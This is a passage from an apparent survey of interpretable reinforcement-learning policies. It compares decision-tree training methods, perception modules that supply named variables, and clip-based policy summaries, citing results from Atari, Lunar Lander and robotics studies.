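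Conservative Q-improvement, the method of Roth and colleagues, grows a decision tree as the agent plays. The tree starts as a single leaf. Each leaf stores a Q-value for every action and a list of tests that could split it in two. For each test, the method estimates the Q-values on either side of the split and how often the agent would reach each side. It uses these to estimate how much the split would raise the whole policy's return, and makes the split if the gain is above a threshold. The threshold falls slowly until a split is made, then jumps back up, which allows time to update the new leaves' Q-values. In a simulated navigation task, the trees had about a tenth as many nodes as those of an older method and earned more reward.

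The method never removes a test, so it can't correct an early mistake. It also has to keep a list of candidate tests for every state variable at every leaf. In the navigation task, three candidates per variable gave the best reward. With 28,224 pixel values, that would make 84,672 candidates per leaf. With six actions, each leaf would need about 1.2 million numbers to store the candidates' Q-values and visit frequencies. A computer could store these for a small tree. The more serious problem is that a test on one pixel rarely changes the return by much. In the lit-pixel example, such a test helps in only one of 7,056 positions, so almost no split would look worthwhile.

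### Soft trees that learn by reinforcement

Another approach fixes the tree's shape in advance and gradually adjusts its parameters, which is possible with soft trees like those of Frosst and Hinton. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) trains such a tree from reward alone, with no network to imitate.

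Silva and colleagues first compared Q-learning with policy gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that turn out well, for training such trees. Their example was a row of four states with rewards in the middle two, and a tree with a single test on the agent's position. The best threshold for that test is 2.5. Q-learning's updates could stop at five thresholds, only one of which was right, while policy gradient updates could stop only at about 2.465. The example is tiny, but it is a good reason to prefer policy gradients, and the researchers trained all their trees with PPO, a policy gradient method.

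After training, they turned each soft tree into an ordinary one by keeping only the largest weight at each node and the most probable action at each leaf. The table shows the average reward before and after.

| Task | Numbers in the state | Soft tree | Ordinary tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 499.5 | 500 |
| Wildfire tracking | 6 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 97.9 | −88.0 | 87.7 |
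| StarCraft II mini-game | 37 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

The soft trees did at least as well as the networks on every task. The conversion barely reduced performance on cart-pole, but on Lunar Lander it turned a good policy into a bad one, much as Ding and colleagues found with their own soft trees. The number of variables doesn't fully explain the loss, since Lunar Lander has far fewer than the StarCraft task. The loss probably depends more on whether a single variable can replace the weighted sum at each node.

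Silva and colleagues avoided high-dimensional inputs in StarCraft II, a strategy game that normally supplies images and expects keyboard and mouse input. They replaced the images with 37 numbers describing the player's three units and the visible enemies, and the controls with ten move and attack commands.

The researchers also tested simulatability by asking 15 people to work out by hand what a policy would do in five cart-pole states. People were faster with the tree than with a neural network and rated it easier to interpret and use, even though the network's weights had been simplified to make the arithmetic easier. After seeing the full network, participants consistently said they would have given up on it. The result is convincing for trees over four named variables, but we can't infer from it how people would cope with larger inputs.

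### Keeping the tree hard during training

The loss at conversion disappears if the tree is an ordinary one throughout training. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called SYMPOL. During training, each node stores a weight and a threshold for every variable. When the tree chooses an action, each node uses only the variable with the largest weight and rounds its answer to yes or no. Rounding normally blocks gradual learning, because a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change the output. SYMPOL therefore calculates its updates as if the rounding had not happened. This is an approximation, but it indicates which way to adjust each stored number.

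Training a decision tree is delicate because a new test at the root can send most states down different branches. Marton and colleagues handle this by collecting more and more play between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount. They also estimate the value of states with a full neural network, which is used only in training and so doesn't make the finished policy harder to read.

Their trees could have up to 255 nodes, but removing redundant branches left about 50 on average. On cart-pole, the trees and the networks both scored a perfect 500, while converted soft trees scored 128. On a pendulum task with three state variables, the trees scored −323, compared with −191 for the networks, −854 for the larger of two kinds of distilled tree, and −1,343 for converted soft trees.

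SYMPOL's trees still did poorly on Lunar Lander. They scored −57, better than the distilled trees in the same experiments (−150 at best) but far below the network's 241. Ringer and Tokic's distilled tree, with up to 1,024 leaves, scored 233 on this task. The comparison is rough because the networks and training differed, but it suggests that small trees do poorly on Lunar Lander however they are trained. Reported results for distillation also vary widely. On cart-pole, trees fitted to a trained agent's actions averaged 66 in Silva and colleagues' experiments and up to 476 in Marton and colleagues' experiments.

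SYMPOL did best in small grid mazes, where the agent sees the nine squares around it and a test in the tree can check, for example, whether there is lava directly ahead. In one maze with lava, its trees scored 0.953, compared with 0.799 for the best distilled trees in the main comparison and 0.760 for the network.

One of these mazes also shows how a readable policy can expose a flaw. The agent always reached the goal, which was always in the top right corner. When Marton and colleagues read the tree, they saw that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava, and had no test for the goal. They correctly predicted that the agent would fail if they moved the goal and the lava. They then trained a new tree with the goal and lava in random positions, and this one had tests for the goal and solved the new mazes. A network trained on the original maze failed in the same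 way, but the flaw was not visible in its weights.

SYMPOL could in principle take pixels as input. At the depth used in these experiments, the tree has 127 tests. Training would involve a weight and a threshold for each of 28,224 inputs at each test, or about 7.2 million numbers in total, which a modern computer can handle. But the finished tree would still have at most 127 tests, each on a single pixel, and the lit-pixel example needs 3,528.

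### Refitting the tree after every round

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* introduces a different way to train an ordinary tree, called DTPO. Here the shape is not fixed in advance. The tree starts as one leaf that gives every action the same probability. The method then repeats a few steps:

1. Play 10,000 steps with the current tree.
2. For each state in this play, work out how the action probabilities should shift to raise the return.
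3. Fit a completely new tree to the shifted probabilities, using the same kind of fast algorithm as CART.
4. Keep the new tree if it improves on the old one by the training measure.

After 1,500 rounds, DTPO takes the best tree and fixes each leaf to its most probable action. Because DTPO builds a new tree every round, it can replace a bad test at the root, which conservative Q-improvement can't do. But each new tree is fitted only to the latest batch, so with a small batch it would lose what the old tree had learned. DTPO therefore needs a lot of data, about 15 million steps in total.

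The study compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, using trees of at most 16 leaves. Their average performance was similar, but they succeeded on different tasks. In a three-dimensional maze, neither VIPER's teacher nor its tree ever reached the goal, while DTPO scored 49.3, close to the 53.2 of a network trained with PPO. On a 12-by-12 frozen lake, where the agent slips and must avoid holes, VIPER scored 0.62 and DTPO only 0.15. VIPER depends on having a good teacher, and DTPO can get stuck in a mediocre policy that no small change improves. Each average covers only three runs, so small differences are unreliable.

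The task with the largest state, 27 numbers, was noughts and crosses against a random opponent. On it, DTPO scored 0.86 and VIPER 0.67, while the networks scored about 0.97. The researchers left out image-based tasks because individual pixels are not informative features.

### A tree that chooses among skills

Motor commands for robots are hard for a small decision tree to produce, so *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the tree only to choose what the robot does next and has a neural network produce the commands.

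One approach starts by cutting recordings of a robot arm at work into ten-step segments. A network learns to sort the segments into a small number of skills (8 or 16, depending on the task), and a second network learns to turn a chosen skill and the current state into motor commands. A soft tree then learns by reinforcement to pick a new skill every ten steps. Finally, the soft tree is distilled into an ordinary tree with 64 leaves. Distillation works better here than for raw motor commands because the tree has to learn only which of a few skills comes next.

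In a simulated kitchen, the arm had to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a burner and switch on a light. The best version of the tree completed 3.25 of the four subtasks on average, compared with 3.08 for a neural network that also used skills. A tree distilled from that network without a fixed set of skills completed 2.11, even though it had 987 leaves. A skill-based tree with only three levels completed 3.03.

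The states in these experiments had 21, 60 and 97 numbers, so SkillTree handles more variables than the other methods here. The kitchen task is easier than its size implies, though, because 30 of its 60 numbers describe the task and never influence a decision. In the 97-number task, where an arm tidies an office, the tree completed an average of two subtasks, compared with 1.48 for the network.

The tree explains only part of what the robot does. It may show that the arm switched to skill 5 because the kettle had passed a certain position, but not why the arm then moved as it did. The skills have no names, so Wen and colleagues ran each one on its own and recorded which subtasks it completed to find out what it does. The method is also not quite training from scratch, since it needs hundreds or thousands of recordings before training the tree can begin.

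Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the tree is not well suited to images. In their experiments, the simulator supplied the positions of the arm and the objects, but a robot with only a camera would first have to work them out from its images.

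## Can a learned perception module supply readable variables?

An agent that acts on images can still have a short, readable policy if a perception module, usually a neural network, first turns each image into a few variables. A decision tree or program then uses those variables to choose the action. In Pong, the module might output the heights of the ball and the player's paddle, and the policy might be "if the ball is above the paddle, move up".

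How much a learned perception module helps the reader depends on where its variables come from. If a network learns them during training, they are latent features with no names. A detector can instead list the objects on the screen. People can also choose named concepts for the module to compute, such as "distance to the nearest gate", or now have a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) choose them. The variables in the Flappy Bird trees of Liu, Sun and colleagues fall somewhere in between, since the network separated the objects but the researchers had to work out what each variable meant.

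### Sixteen features without names

*ReShap* tests the first kind of variable on two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. The image layers of each agent's network compress four frames of 84 by 84 pixels into 16 numbers. The researchers ran each trained agent for 1,000 episodes, recorded the 16 numbers and the chosen action at every step, and fitted three kinds of surrogate: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression. The logistic regression computes a weighted sum for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. The linear regression computes a single weighted sum and rounds it to the nearest action number.

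The method replaces an earlier one by Qian and Zhao, which used far less data. The earlier method searched for one state on the border between each pair of actions, so the nine actions of Ms. Pac-Man gave 36 training states and the 18 actions of Road Runner gave 153. In the newer method's tree for Ms. Pac-Man, a single leaf covers 76,141 recorded states.

Both methods also measure how much each feature matters, using Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among the members of a team. For feature $i$ out of $n$, the value is

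$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(C)$ is the policy's average output when one knows only the features in $C$. Suppose there are two features, and the agent goes left with probability 0.2 on average, 0.5 if we know only feature A, 0.3 if we know only feature B, and 0.8 if we know both. Learning A raises the probability by 0.3 if it comes first and by 0.5 if it comes second, so A's Shapley value is 0.4. B's is 0.2, and together they account for the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.8. These values can show that feature 13 matters more than feature 7, but not what either of them is. In the newer method they don't affect the trees at all.

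The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's. DQN is the deep Q-network from earlier sections, and A2C is a simpler algorithm related to PPO. For Lunar Lander, the surrogates used the usual eight physical variables instead of latent features.

| Task | Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
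| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner | DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar Lander | PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar Lander | DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
| Lunar Lander | A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

Linear regression fails because action numbers are only labels. It rounds a sum to choose an action, which treats action 9 as halfway between actions 8 and 10, though it isn't in any useful sense.

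The table leaves out A2C in the Atari games because each agent always chose the same action, 8 in Ms. Pac-Man and 4 in Road Runner. A tree with a single leaf copies such an agent perfectly, so perfect fidelity is meaningless here, as *ReShap* acknowledges.

In both Atari games, the trees play about as well as the PPO and DQN agents. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the image layers are part of the agent. Training has already shaped their output into numbers that are useful for choosing actions, so the tree only has to copy the last step, from those numbers to an action.

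The Lunar Lander results again show that fidelity and return can diverge. The tree distilled from the DQN agent chose the same action as the agent in 78.0% of states but earned less than half of the agent's return. Logistic regression matched the agent in 73.0% of states and earned nearly double its return. Qian and Zhao had found a similar divergence in Road Runner, where a tree that agreed with its DQN agent only 54.7% of the time outscored it. The newer paper concludes that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That suits a surrogate meant to replace the network, but if the surrogate is meant to explain the network, earning nearly double the agent's return suggests that it behaves too differently to do so reliably.

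### Reading the trees

One path through the Ms. Pac-Man tree goes right because feature 13 (6.81) is above 0.81, left because feature 7 (0.00) is at most 1.97, and left again because feature 11 (11.71) is at most 20.08. It ends at action 7, which is the agent's choice in 99.7% of the recorded states that reach this leaf. A path of the same length in the Lunar Lander tree leads to firing the main engine if the craft is falling, is not turning too fast in one direction, and is falling faster than a second threshold. The two paths are equally easy to compute, but only the second gives a reason that a person could agree or disagree with.

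The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal language model, to explain the Ms. Pac-Man path in terms of the game. Its output only repeated the path, stating that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two were below theirs. The model had no other information to use. *ReShap* acknowledges that the "extracted state features lack explicit semantic meanings."

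The researchers cut off the printed trees at depth three to keep them legible, which leaves at most eight leaves, but the scores in the table belong to the full trees. A tree with eight leaves can output at most eight of Road Runner's 18 actions. When Ringer and Tokic pruned a Lunar Lander tree, its return changed by as much as 99 points, so the short trees may not play like the full ones. The results therefore show that a tree over 16 features can match the agent and that one can fit on a page, but not that the same tree can do both.

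### Fifty people and a tree that doesn't fit the questions

*ReShap* also reports a study with 50 participants. As in Qian and Zhao's study, they had to work out by hand which action a tree would choose and then rate their trust in the tree. The *ReShap* study used four game states and a tree from the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man.

The four questions don't fit the tree the paper refers to. The tree's first test is on feature 13, but every question gives values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so nobody could get past the root. The values are also on the wrong scale. The thresholds on the worked path range from 0.81 to 20.08, while the questions contain values such as 15,111.683.

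The questions do fit the older tree of Qian and Zhao, which first compares feature 12 with a threshold of 14,173.283, then tests feature 4 and feature 2. The second question, for example, follows the left side of that tree to action 7. The questions were most likely left over from the earlier paper, whose own study had 30 participants. If so, the newer study tested the older tree, which was fitted to a few dozen border states, and its results can't support the claim that people understand the new tree.

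Even with matching questions, four correct answers would show only that the participant could simulate the tree, not that they had learned anything about how the agent plays Ms. Pac-Man.

### Trees that compare objects

When the input is a list of objects, every variable already has a name. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* introduced INTERPRETER, which distils a neural agent into a small tree and prints it as a Python program of nested if-statements. For Atari games, it uses the object positions that OCAtari reads from the console's memory.

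Its main addition to the usual procedure is that a test can use the difference between two variables as well as a single variable. The ball's height minus the paddle's height shows whether the ball is above the paddle. The player's current position minus the previous one shows which way the player is moving. These tests are still easy to read, and they made a large difference. With ordinary tests on one variable at a time, no tree came close to the neural agents on the Atari games, even with many nodes. (VIPER's Pong trees managed with such tests, but they had ready-made velocities as inputs and used far more nodes.)

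The drawback is a much longer list of candidate tests. Seaquest has 172 variables in this setup, which makes 14,706 possible pairs, and the program ran out of memory. The researchers therefore removed variables that never change, such as the horizontal position of a paddle in Pong. That left Seaquest with 54 variables and 1,431 pairs.

With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER's trees matched or beat the neural agents on six of eight Atari games, and the paper describes the other two as comparable. For Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, 16 nodes were enough. Elsewhere, however, the paper reports that no tree of up to 64 nodes matched the network in Tennis, where the player changes sides of the net. Two 32-node programs, one for each side, did better than a single 64-node program. All these comparisons are relative to the network's own score, so a tree can match a network that plays badly.

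In Seaquest, for example, both the network and the tree collected divers but rarely brought them to the surface, because the game gives points for killing enemies, not for each diver saved. The researchers added one line to the top of a 32-node program to send the submarine up if there is a diver in the list. The share of runs in which the program saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

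In a user study, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated Pong policies from four methods on how well they could see which inputs matter, how the policy uses them, and whether it acts for the right reasons. INTERPRETER received the highest ratings on all three. The participants were specialists, the study used one simple game, and nobody had to predict a policy's actions.

### How a readable agent exposed a shortcut in Pong

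Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, went a step further and gave the policy relations between objects as variables in their own right. Their agents, called SCoBots, work in three stages:

1. An object extractor lists the objects with their positions, sizes, colours and orientations.
2. A fixed set of functions computes relations from the list, such as the distance between two objects along one axis, an object's speed, or the point where a path crosses another object's line.
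3. A policy chooses the action from these relations. The researchers first trained a small neural network for this and then distilled it into a decision tree with VIPER.

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named variables through which all the information must pass. In the game Skiing, for example, a decision tree steers right when the horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Because the names are meaningful, people can also remove a variable they consider irrelevant or use one to define an extra reward.

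On nine Atari games, the SCoBots scored about as well as networks trained on pixels, and slightly better on five, including Seaquest. The comparison favours the SCoBots somewhat, because people had pruned their variables and, in some games, added rewards. In Skiing, the standard reward penalises every second and only counts the gates at the end. With extra rewards for speed and for approaching the flags, SCoBots reached human scores, while both the pixel agents and the SCoBots without help did worse than random play. The trees may also be fairly deep, since the researchers suggest trying shallower ones next.

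Removing the relations lowered the tree agents' scores in six of the nine games, but lowered the neural versions' scores only in Seaquest. Unlike a network, which can compute a distance from two positions, a tree needs the distance as an input.

The most important result came from reading a tree for Pong, which moved its paddle according to the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This looked like an odd way to play, so Delfosse and colleagues examined the opponent and found that the game makes its paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. The correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle is above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle is in some ways a more reliable guide to the ball's position.

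To find out whether this mattered, the researchers took agents trained on normal Pong and tested them on modified versions of the game. In one version, the opponent is invisible but still plays. In another, it stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, so its position no longer indicates the ball's height. With the opponent invisible, both SCoBots and pixel agents fell to the level of random play, even though the ball was still visible. Other agents trained with DQN suffered similar drops.

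Saliency maps had shown no sign of this. For the pixel agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly. They showed which parts of the screen affected the decision but not how the agent used them.

A network might do badly against an invisible opponent simply because it has never seen a screen with one paddle. The version with the motionless opponent is better evidence, because everything is still on the screen and only the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball is gone. Many policies fail in that version too, according to the INTERPRETER paper.

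Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, which could then play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. The INTERPRETER paper edited its Pong program without retraining. One of the program's six tests used the opponent's height, and the researchers replaced it with the ball's height. The edited program played normal Pong as well as before and no longer got worse when the opponent stood still.

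The tree came from a different network, which had learned from objects, so it did not prove anything about the pixel agents. It gave the researchers a suspicion that they could test on any agent by changing the game. This is a good use for a readable policy, even one that does not faithfully copy the agent in question, as long as someone runs the test.

### Letting a vision-language model choose the variables

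In Atari games, researchers can read objects from the game's memory, but a new environment may have no list of objects and no obvious set of concepts. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses existing models to choose the concepts. Its system, iTRACE, first gives GPT-4o example images and a short description of the task, then asks which variables matter for decisions. For Skiing, the answer included the positions of the next gate's two poles, the position of the nearest tree, and the skier's position and horizontal speed. The researchers asked 50 times and kept the most common answer.

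The researchers then had to measure these variables in every image. Segment Anything, a general-purpose model, outlined the regions of each image, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote code to find, say, the skier among them. The researchers again generated 50 versions of the code, discarded any that crashed or gave nearly constant output on 100 test images, grouped the rest by output, and took the code from the largest group.

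This code was about 20,000 times too slow for reinforcement learning, mainly because of the segmentation. The researchers therefore trained a small network on 7,000 images to produce the same variables. They then trained a tree with PPO to act on these variables, so the tree is the agent's policy and not a copy of another one. Each test in the tree uses one variable, and each leaf has a short weighted sum for each action.

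The system ran on a simple motorway simulation, Skiing, and a grid world in which the agent must walk to a red ball. According to the paper, the trees outperformed neural networks given the same variables and came close to networks trained on pixels. The paper also concludes that the vision-language models could not write good policies themselves. However, both models date from 2024, and *Code to Control* has since shown that language models can write strong programs for several Atari games.

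The small network reproduced the yes-or-no variables with about 95% to 100% accuracy. Its mean squared error was below 0.005 for most numerical variables, but 1.153 for one in the motorway task. These figures measure agreement with the generated code, not with what is in the image. In Skiing, the example labels that guided the code sometimes missed the skier or marked decorations at the bottom of the screen as one. The paper argues that the code works as long as some examples are correct. That may well be true, but a network that perfectly copied a systematic mistake in the code would still score 100%. A majority vote among 50 programs doesn't rule out such a mistake, since they could all share it.

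The process is also not fully automatic, because the researchers had to adapt by hand the code for speeds and other changes over time. Readers still need to know how the named variables are set. When no ball is in view in the grid world, for example, the system sets the ball's coordinates to 0 and −5, and a reader who didn't know this might think the agent was turning towards a ball behind it. The researchers did not test whether people understand the trees.

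### Does the opacity just move into perception?

An obvious objection to all these systems is that the network that turns pixels into "ball at height 40" is no more readable than the original agent. If most of the difficulty in Pong lies in seeing where things are, the tree explains only the easy part of the task.

The perception module and the decision tree can be checked separately, and the module is now much easier to check because the ball's position has a known correct answer, unlike the agent's best action. One can label a few thousand images by hand, or take the positions from the console's memory as OCAtari does, and count the module's errors. One can then read the tree, edit it or verify it with a solver, without worrying about pixels. It also helps to train the two parts separately, as Delfosse and colleagues do. If a single reward trained both, the module might start to output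 something other than the ball's height under that name because it led to a higher score.

I find no comparable reply for latent features.

Variables can be checked separately only if they have a meaning outside the network. Feature 13 has no such meaning, so there is no correct value that a person could assign to it when labeling an image.

Even with named variables, checking the perception module and the tree separately doesn't guarantee that the whole agent works. A proof about the tree applies to the variables it receives, so a tree that provably never misses the ball can still miss it if the module reports the wrong height. Small errors matter most near a threshold. For example, the Skiing rule steers right when the left flag is more than 15 pixels away. If each reported position has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, the error in the distance has a standard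 deviation of about 4.2 pixels. When the true distance is 18 pixels, the agent will then read it as less than 15, and take the wrong branch, about one time in four.

Delfosse and colleagues tested errors of this size and a 5% chance of missing an object. Agents that trained with the noise did about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. This is encouraging, but the agents tested were the neural versions, and a tree with sharp thresholds might perform worse with the same noise.

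The perception module and the policy can also affect each other in ways that checking each separately would miss. In Pong, the ball flickers in what the agent sees, which probably helped push the policy towards watching the opponent's paddle instead. Explaining the tree's strange preference for that paddle therefore requires testing the detector as well, which would show that the ball is occasionally missing.

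### What a fixed list leaves out

A policy can use only the variables it is given. If the variables for Seaquest don't include the oxygen level, the policy can't learn to surface when oxygen runs low, as the INTERPRETER paper points out. Such a gap usually shows up as a poor score if the agent trains on these variables from the start, and someone can then add the missing one.

Missing variables are more dangerous when the tree is supposed to explain an existing agent that sees the whole image. If that agent relies on something outside the list, the tree has to imitate it using the listed variables. The tree may do so very well if those variables are correlated with what the agent uses, and the reader then gets a clear and plausible but wrong explanation of the agent's behavior.

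INTERPRETER includes an example where the right answer is known, because the researchers distilled a human expert's rule for fertilising maize in a crop simulation. As the paper describes it, the rule applies set amounts of fertiliser 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The distilled program chose exactly the same amounts every time, but its tests compare nitrogen with the number of days since planting, the weight of the grain and the plant's biomass. An agronomist confirmed that these variables make sense, and a crop's need for nitrogen does depend on its growth. The expert's rule uses only the number of days since planting, but a reader of the program would naturally conclude that the expert also checks how the plants are growing.

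In Pong, a tree can reveal the shortcut only if its input variables include the opponent's paddle, as they did for the SCoBots tree. Bastani and colleagues gave their Pong tree only the ball and the player's own paddle, and it achieved a perfect score. If their network was following the opponent, the tree would have shown those moves as responses to the ball. It would have lost little fidelity, because the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99% correlated. Checking this would require running the network itself against an opponent that stands still.

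## What do selected examples of behaviour show about an agent?

A policy summary doesn't have to turn pixels into readable variables because the viewer interprets the image. Someone watching clips of Ms. Pac-Man can see the ghosts, walls and pellets, so nobody has to build an object detector or name 16 latent features. The method only has to choose which moments to show, which takes a few numbers per step, typically one Q-value for each action. Pong has six actions, so this means six numbers per step, however large the agent's input is.

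People can read an agent's rule directly from a decision tree, but they have to infer it from clips of the agent's behaviour. How well a summary made of clips works therefore depends on what viewers conclude from it, which only user studies can measure.

### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced the method that later studies of video summaries usually compare themselves with. It scores each state by how much depends on the choice of action there:

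$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

This score, called importance, equals the weight VIPER gives a state if the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. VIPER uses it to decide which states a tree must get right, while HIGHLIGHTS uses it to choose which states to show people.

The algorithm works while the trained agent plays:

1. Compute the importance of each state the agent reaches.
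2. If the summary has fewer than five clips, add this state. Otherwise, add it only if it is more important than the least important state in the summary, which it then replaces.
3. Cut a clip of 40 steps around the state, made up of the 29 steps before it, the state itself and the ten steps after it.
4. Wait 50 steps before considering another state, so that clips don't overlap.
5. Stop after 50 games.

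Each clip includes the surrounding steps because a single moment is hard to interpret. A small drawback of the waiting rule is that an even more important state 20 steps later can't have its own clip.

### Five moments and two clips

Suppose Pac-Man reaches five states, far enough apart that the waiting rule doesn't matter, and the summary has room for only two of them. The Q-values below are invented. The last two columns give other measures of importance that researchers have used.

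| Situation | Q-values of the four moves | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus average | Highest minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet corridor | 260, 258, 255, 255 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Ghost close on the left | 300, 290, 280, 20 | 280 | 77.5 | 10 |
| Ghost close on the right | 250, 240, 230, 0 | 250 | 70 | 10 |
| Ghosts on three sides | 200, 20, 10, 10 | 190 | 140 | 180 |
| Power pellet within reach | 320, 210, 205, 205 | 115 | 85 | 110 |

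HIGHLIGHTS picks the two states with a single ghost nearby. It sensibly leaves out the quiet corridor, but it also leaves out the power pellet and the state where Pac-Man is nearly surrounded. In both chosen states, three of the four moves are safe, so the clips show little skill. When Pac-Man is nearly surrounded, only one move is good, and a viewer would learn more from seeing whether the agent finds it. The other two measures would choose this state and the power pellet.

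The two chosen clips are also nearly the same. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV tries to prevent this by comparing each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, instead of the least important one. If the five states arrive in the order of the table, the corridor and the ghost on the left fill the summary first. The ghost on the right and the near-surrounded state are both most similar to the ghost on the left and less important, so the algorithm drops them. The power pellet is most similar to the quiet corridor and replaces it. The viewer then sees two different skills, but still not the narrow escape.

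But the result depends on the order of the states. If the two single-ghost states came first, they would fill the summary, and none of the other three could replace either.

### Can viewers pick the better agent?

Amir and Amir tested the clips with three Ms. Pac-Man agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants saw summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them ten cents.

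In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, clips from random moments and clips from the start of play. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with opening clips. Someone who would be right half the time with random clips would be right about 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, probably because the best agent took more risks early on.

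A second experiment with 48 people tested the diverse variant. For the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with this variant as with ordinary HIGHLIGHTS. It made no significant difference for the other pairs. Many participants mentioned that the weakest agent's summary included a clip in which a ghost ate Pac-Man.

These results are good evidence that selected examples help people choose between agents. They don't show that viewers could predict an agent's moves, and Amir and Amir suggest testing this too. Their agents also took seven high-level features as input rather than pixels, although the importance formula would be the same for either.

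### Critical states

A person supervising a robot needs to know when to take over. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing the states in which the robot's own Q-values indicate that the choice of action matters. They call a state critical if

$$\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \bar{Q}^{\pi}(s) > t$$

where $\bar{Q}^{\pi}(s)$ is the average Q-value of all the actions in that state and $t$ is a threshold. The formula compares the best action with a random one, while HIGHLIGHTS compares it with the worst. Another version looks for states in which the policy gives nearly all its probability to a few actions. This only works if the agent acts randomly when the choice doesn't matter, so the researchers used a training method that rewards randomness. Even then, they found the Q-values more reliable.

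They first studied how people react to mistakes, using sets of Pong states they had assembled by hand. People noticed a bad action on the screen much more readily than a missing situation. Of the 72 participants, those who saw the paddle make a wrong move trusted the policy much less. When the set left out states in which the paddle had to move up at once, viewers should have suspected that the policy might miss such balls, but their trust ratings did not fall significantly, and there was only weak evidence that they would take over more often.

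The main study used two neural networks that steered a simulated car. They crashed about equally often, once in 700 steps and once in 640, but the second had trained for less time and failed in some simple traffic situations. From 10,000 steps of driving by each network, the researchers took the most critical 10%, grouped them into ten clusters and picked the most critical state from each. Each of the 60 participants saw either these critical states, a minute of continuous driving or a random selection of states. Only those who saw the critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the second network than from the first. They also gave the second network lower trust ratings, but that difference was not significant.

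Huang and colleagues' clustering and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV both need a measure of how similar two states are. High-dimensional inputs can make similarity hard to measure. For example, two Pong frames with the ball in different places differ in only a few pixels, so a simple pixel comparison would rate them as almost identical. Huang and colleagues instead compared the activity in the network's last hidden layer. It is hard to check what counts as similar in that layer, but a poor measure does limited harm. The summary may repeat itself or miss a kind of situation, though each clip still shows what the agent did.

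### Examples from which a viewer could learn the policy

Another approach treats the summary as a lesson. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, choose the set $T$ of $k$ examples from which a simulated learner $M$ can best reconstruct the agent's policy $\pi^*$:

$$\max_{T}\ \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\, \pi^*\big) \quad \text{subject to } |T| = k$$

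Here $\hat{\pi}(T,M)$ is the policy that the learner infers from the examples, and $\rho$ measures how similar it is to the original. The best examples depend on how the learner infers the policy. An imitation learner predicts the action in a new state from the most similar examples. A learner that uses inverse reinforcement learning first infers what the agent is rewarded for and then works out which actions would earn that reward. In simulations, summaries usually worked best for the kind of learner they were designed for.

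Lage and colleagues then showed 147 people a summary, which stayed on the screen while they predicted nine actions it did not include. In a simulated HIV treatment task, the state was six blood measurements, drawn as a bar chart, and there were four possible treatments. Participants predicted 45% of the actions correctly with examples chosen for an imitation learner and 33% with examples chosen for a reward-inferring learner, compared with 25% for guessing. In a grid world with coloured tiles, accuracy was 38% and 37% respectively, compared with 20% for guessing. The matching computer learners scored between 67% and 100% on the same questions.

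Participants learned something but still got most predictions wrong. The test may be harder than ordinary play, because the researchers chose states in which every action was equally common. Some also generalised from the wrong features. In the grid world, a few decided the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told in the instructions that it navigated only by colour.

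In the grid world, participants who described working out the agent's goal predicted 66% of actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who described comparing examples. Participants chose their own strategies, so the better predictors may just have been more careful. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a study of two grid-world robots, Narayan (2025) also found that people who inferred the robot's rewards made the best predictions.

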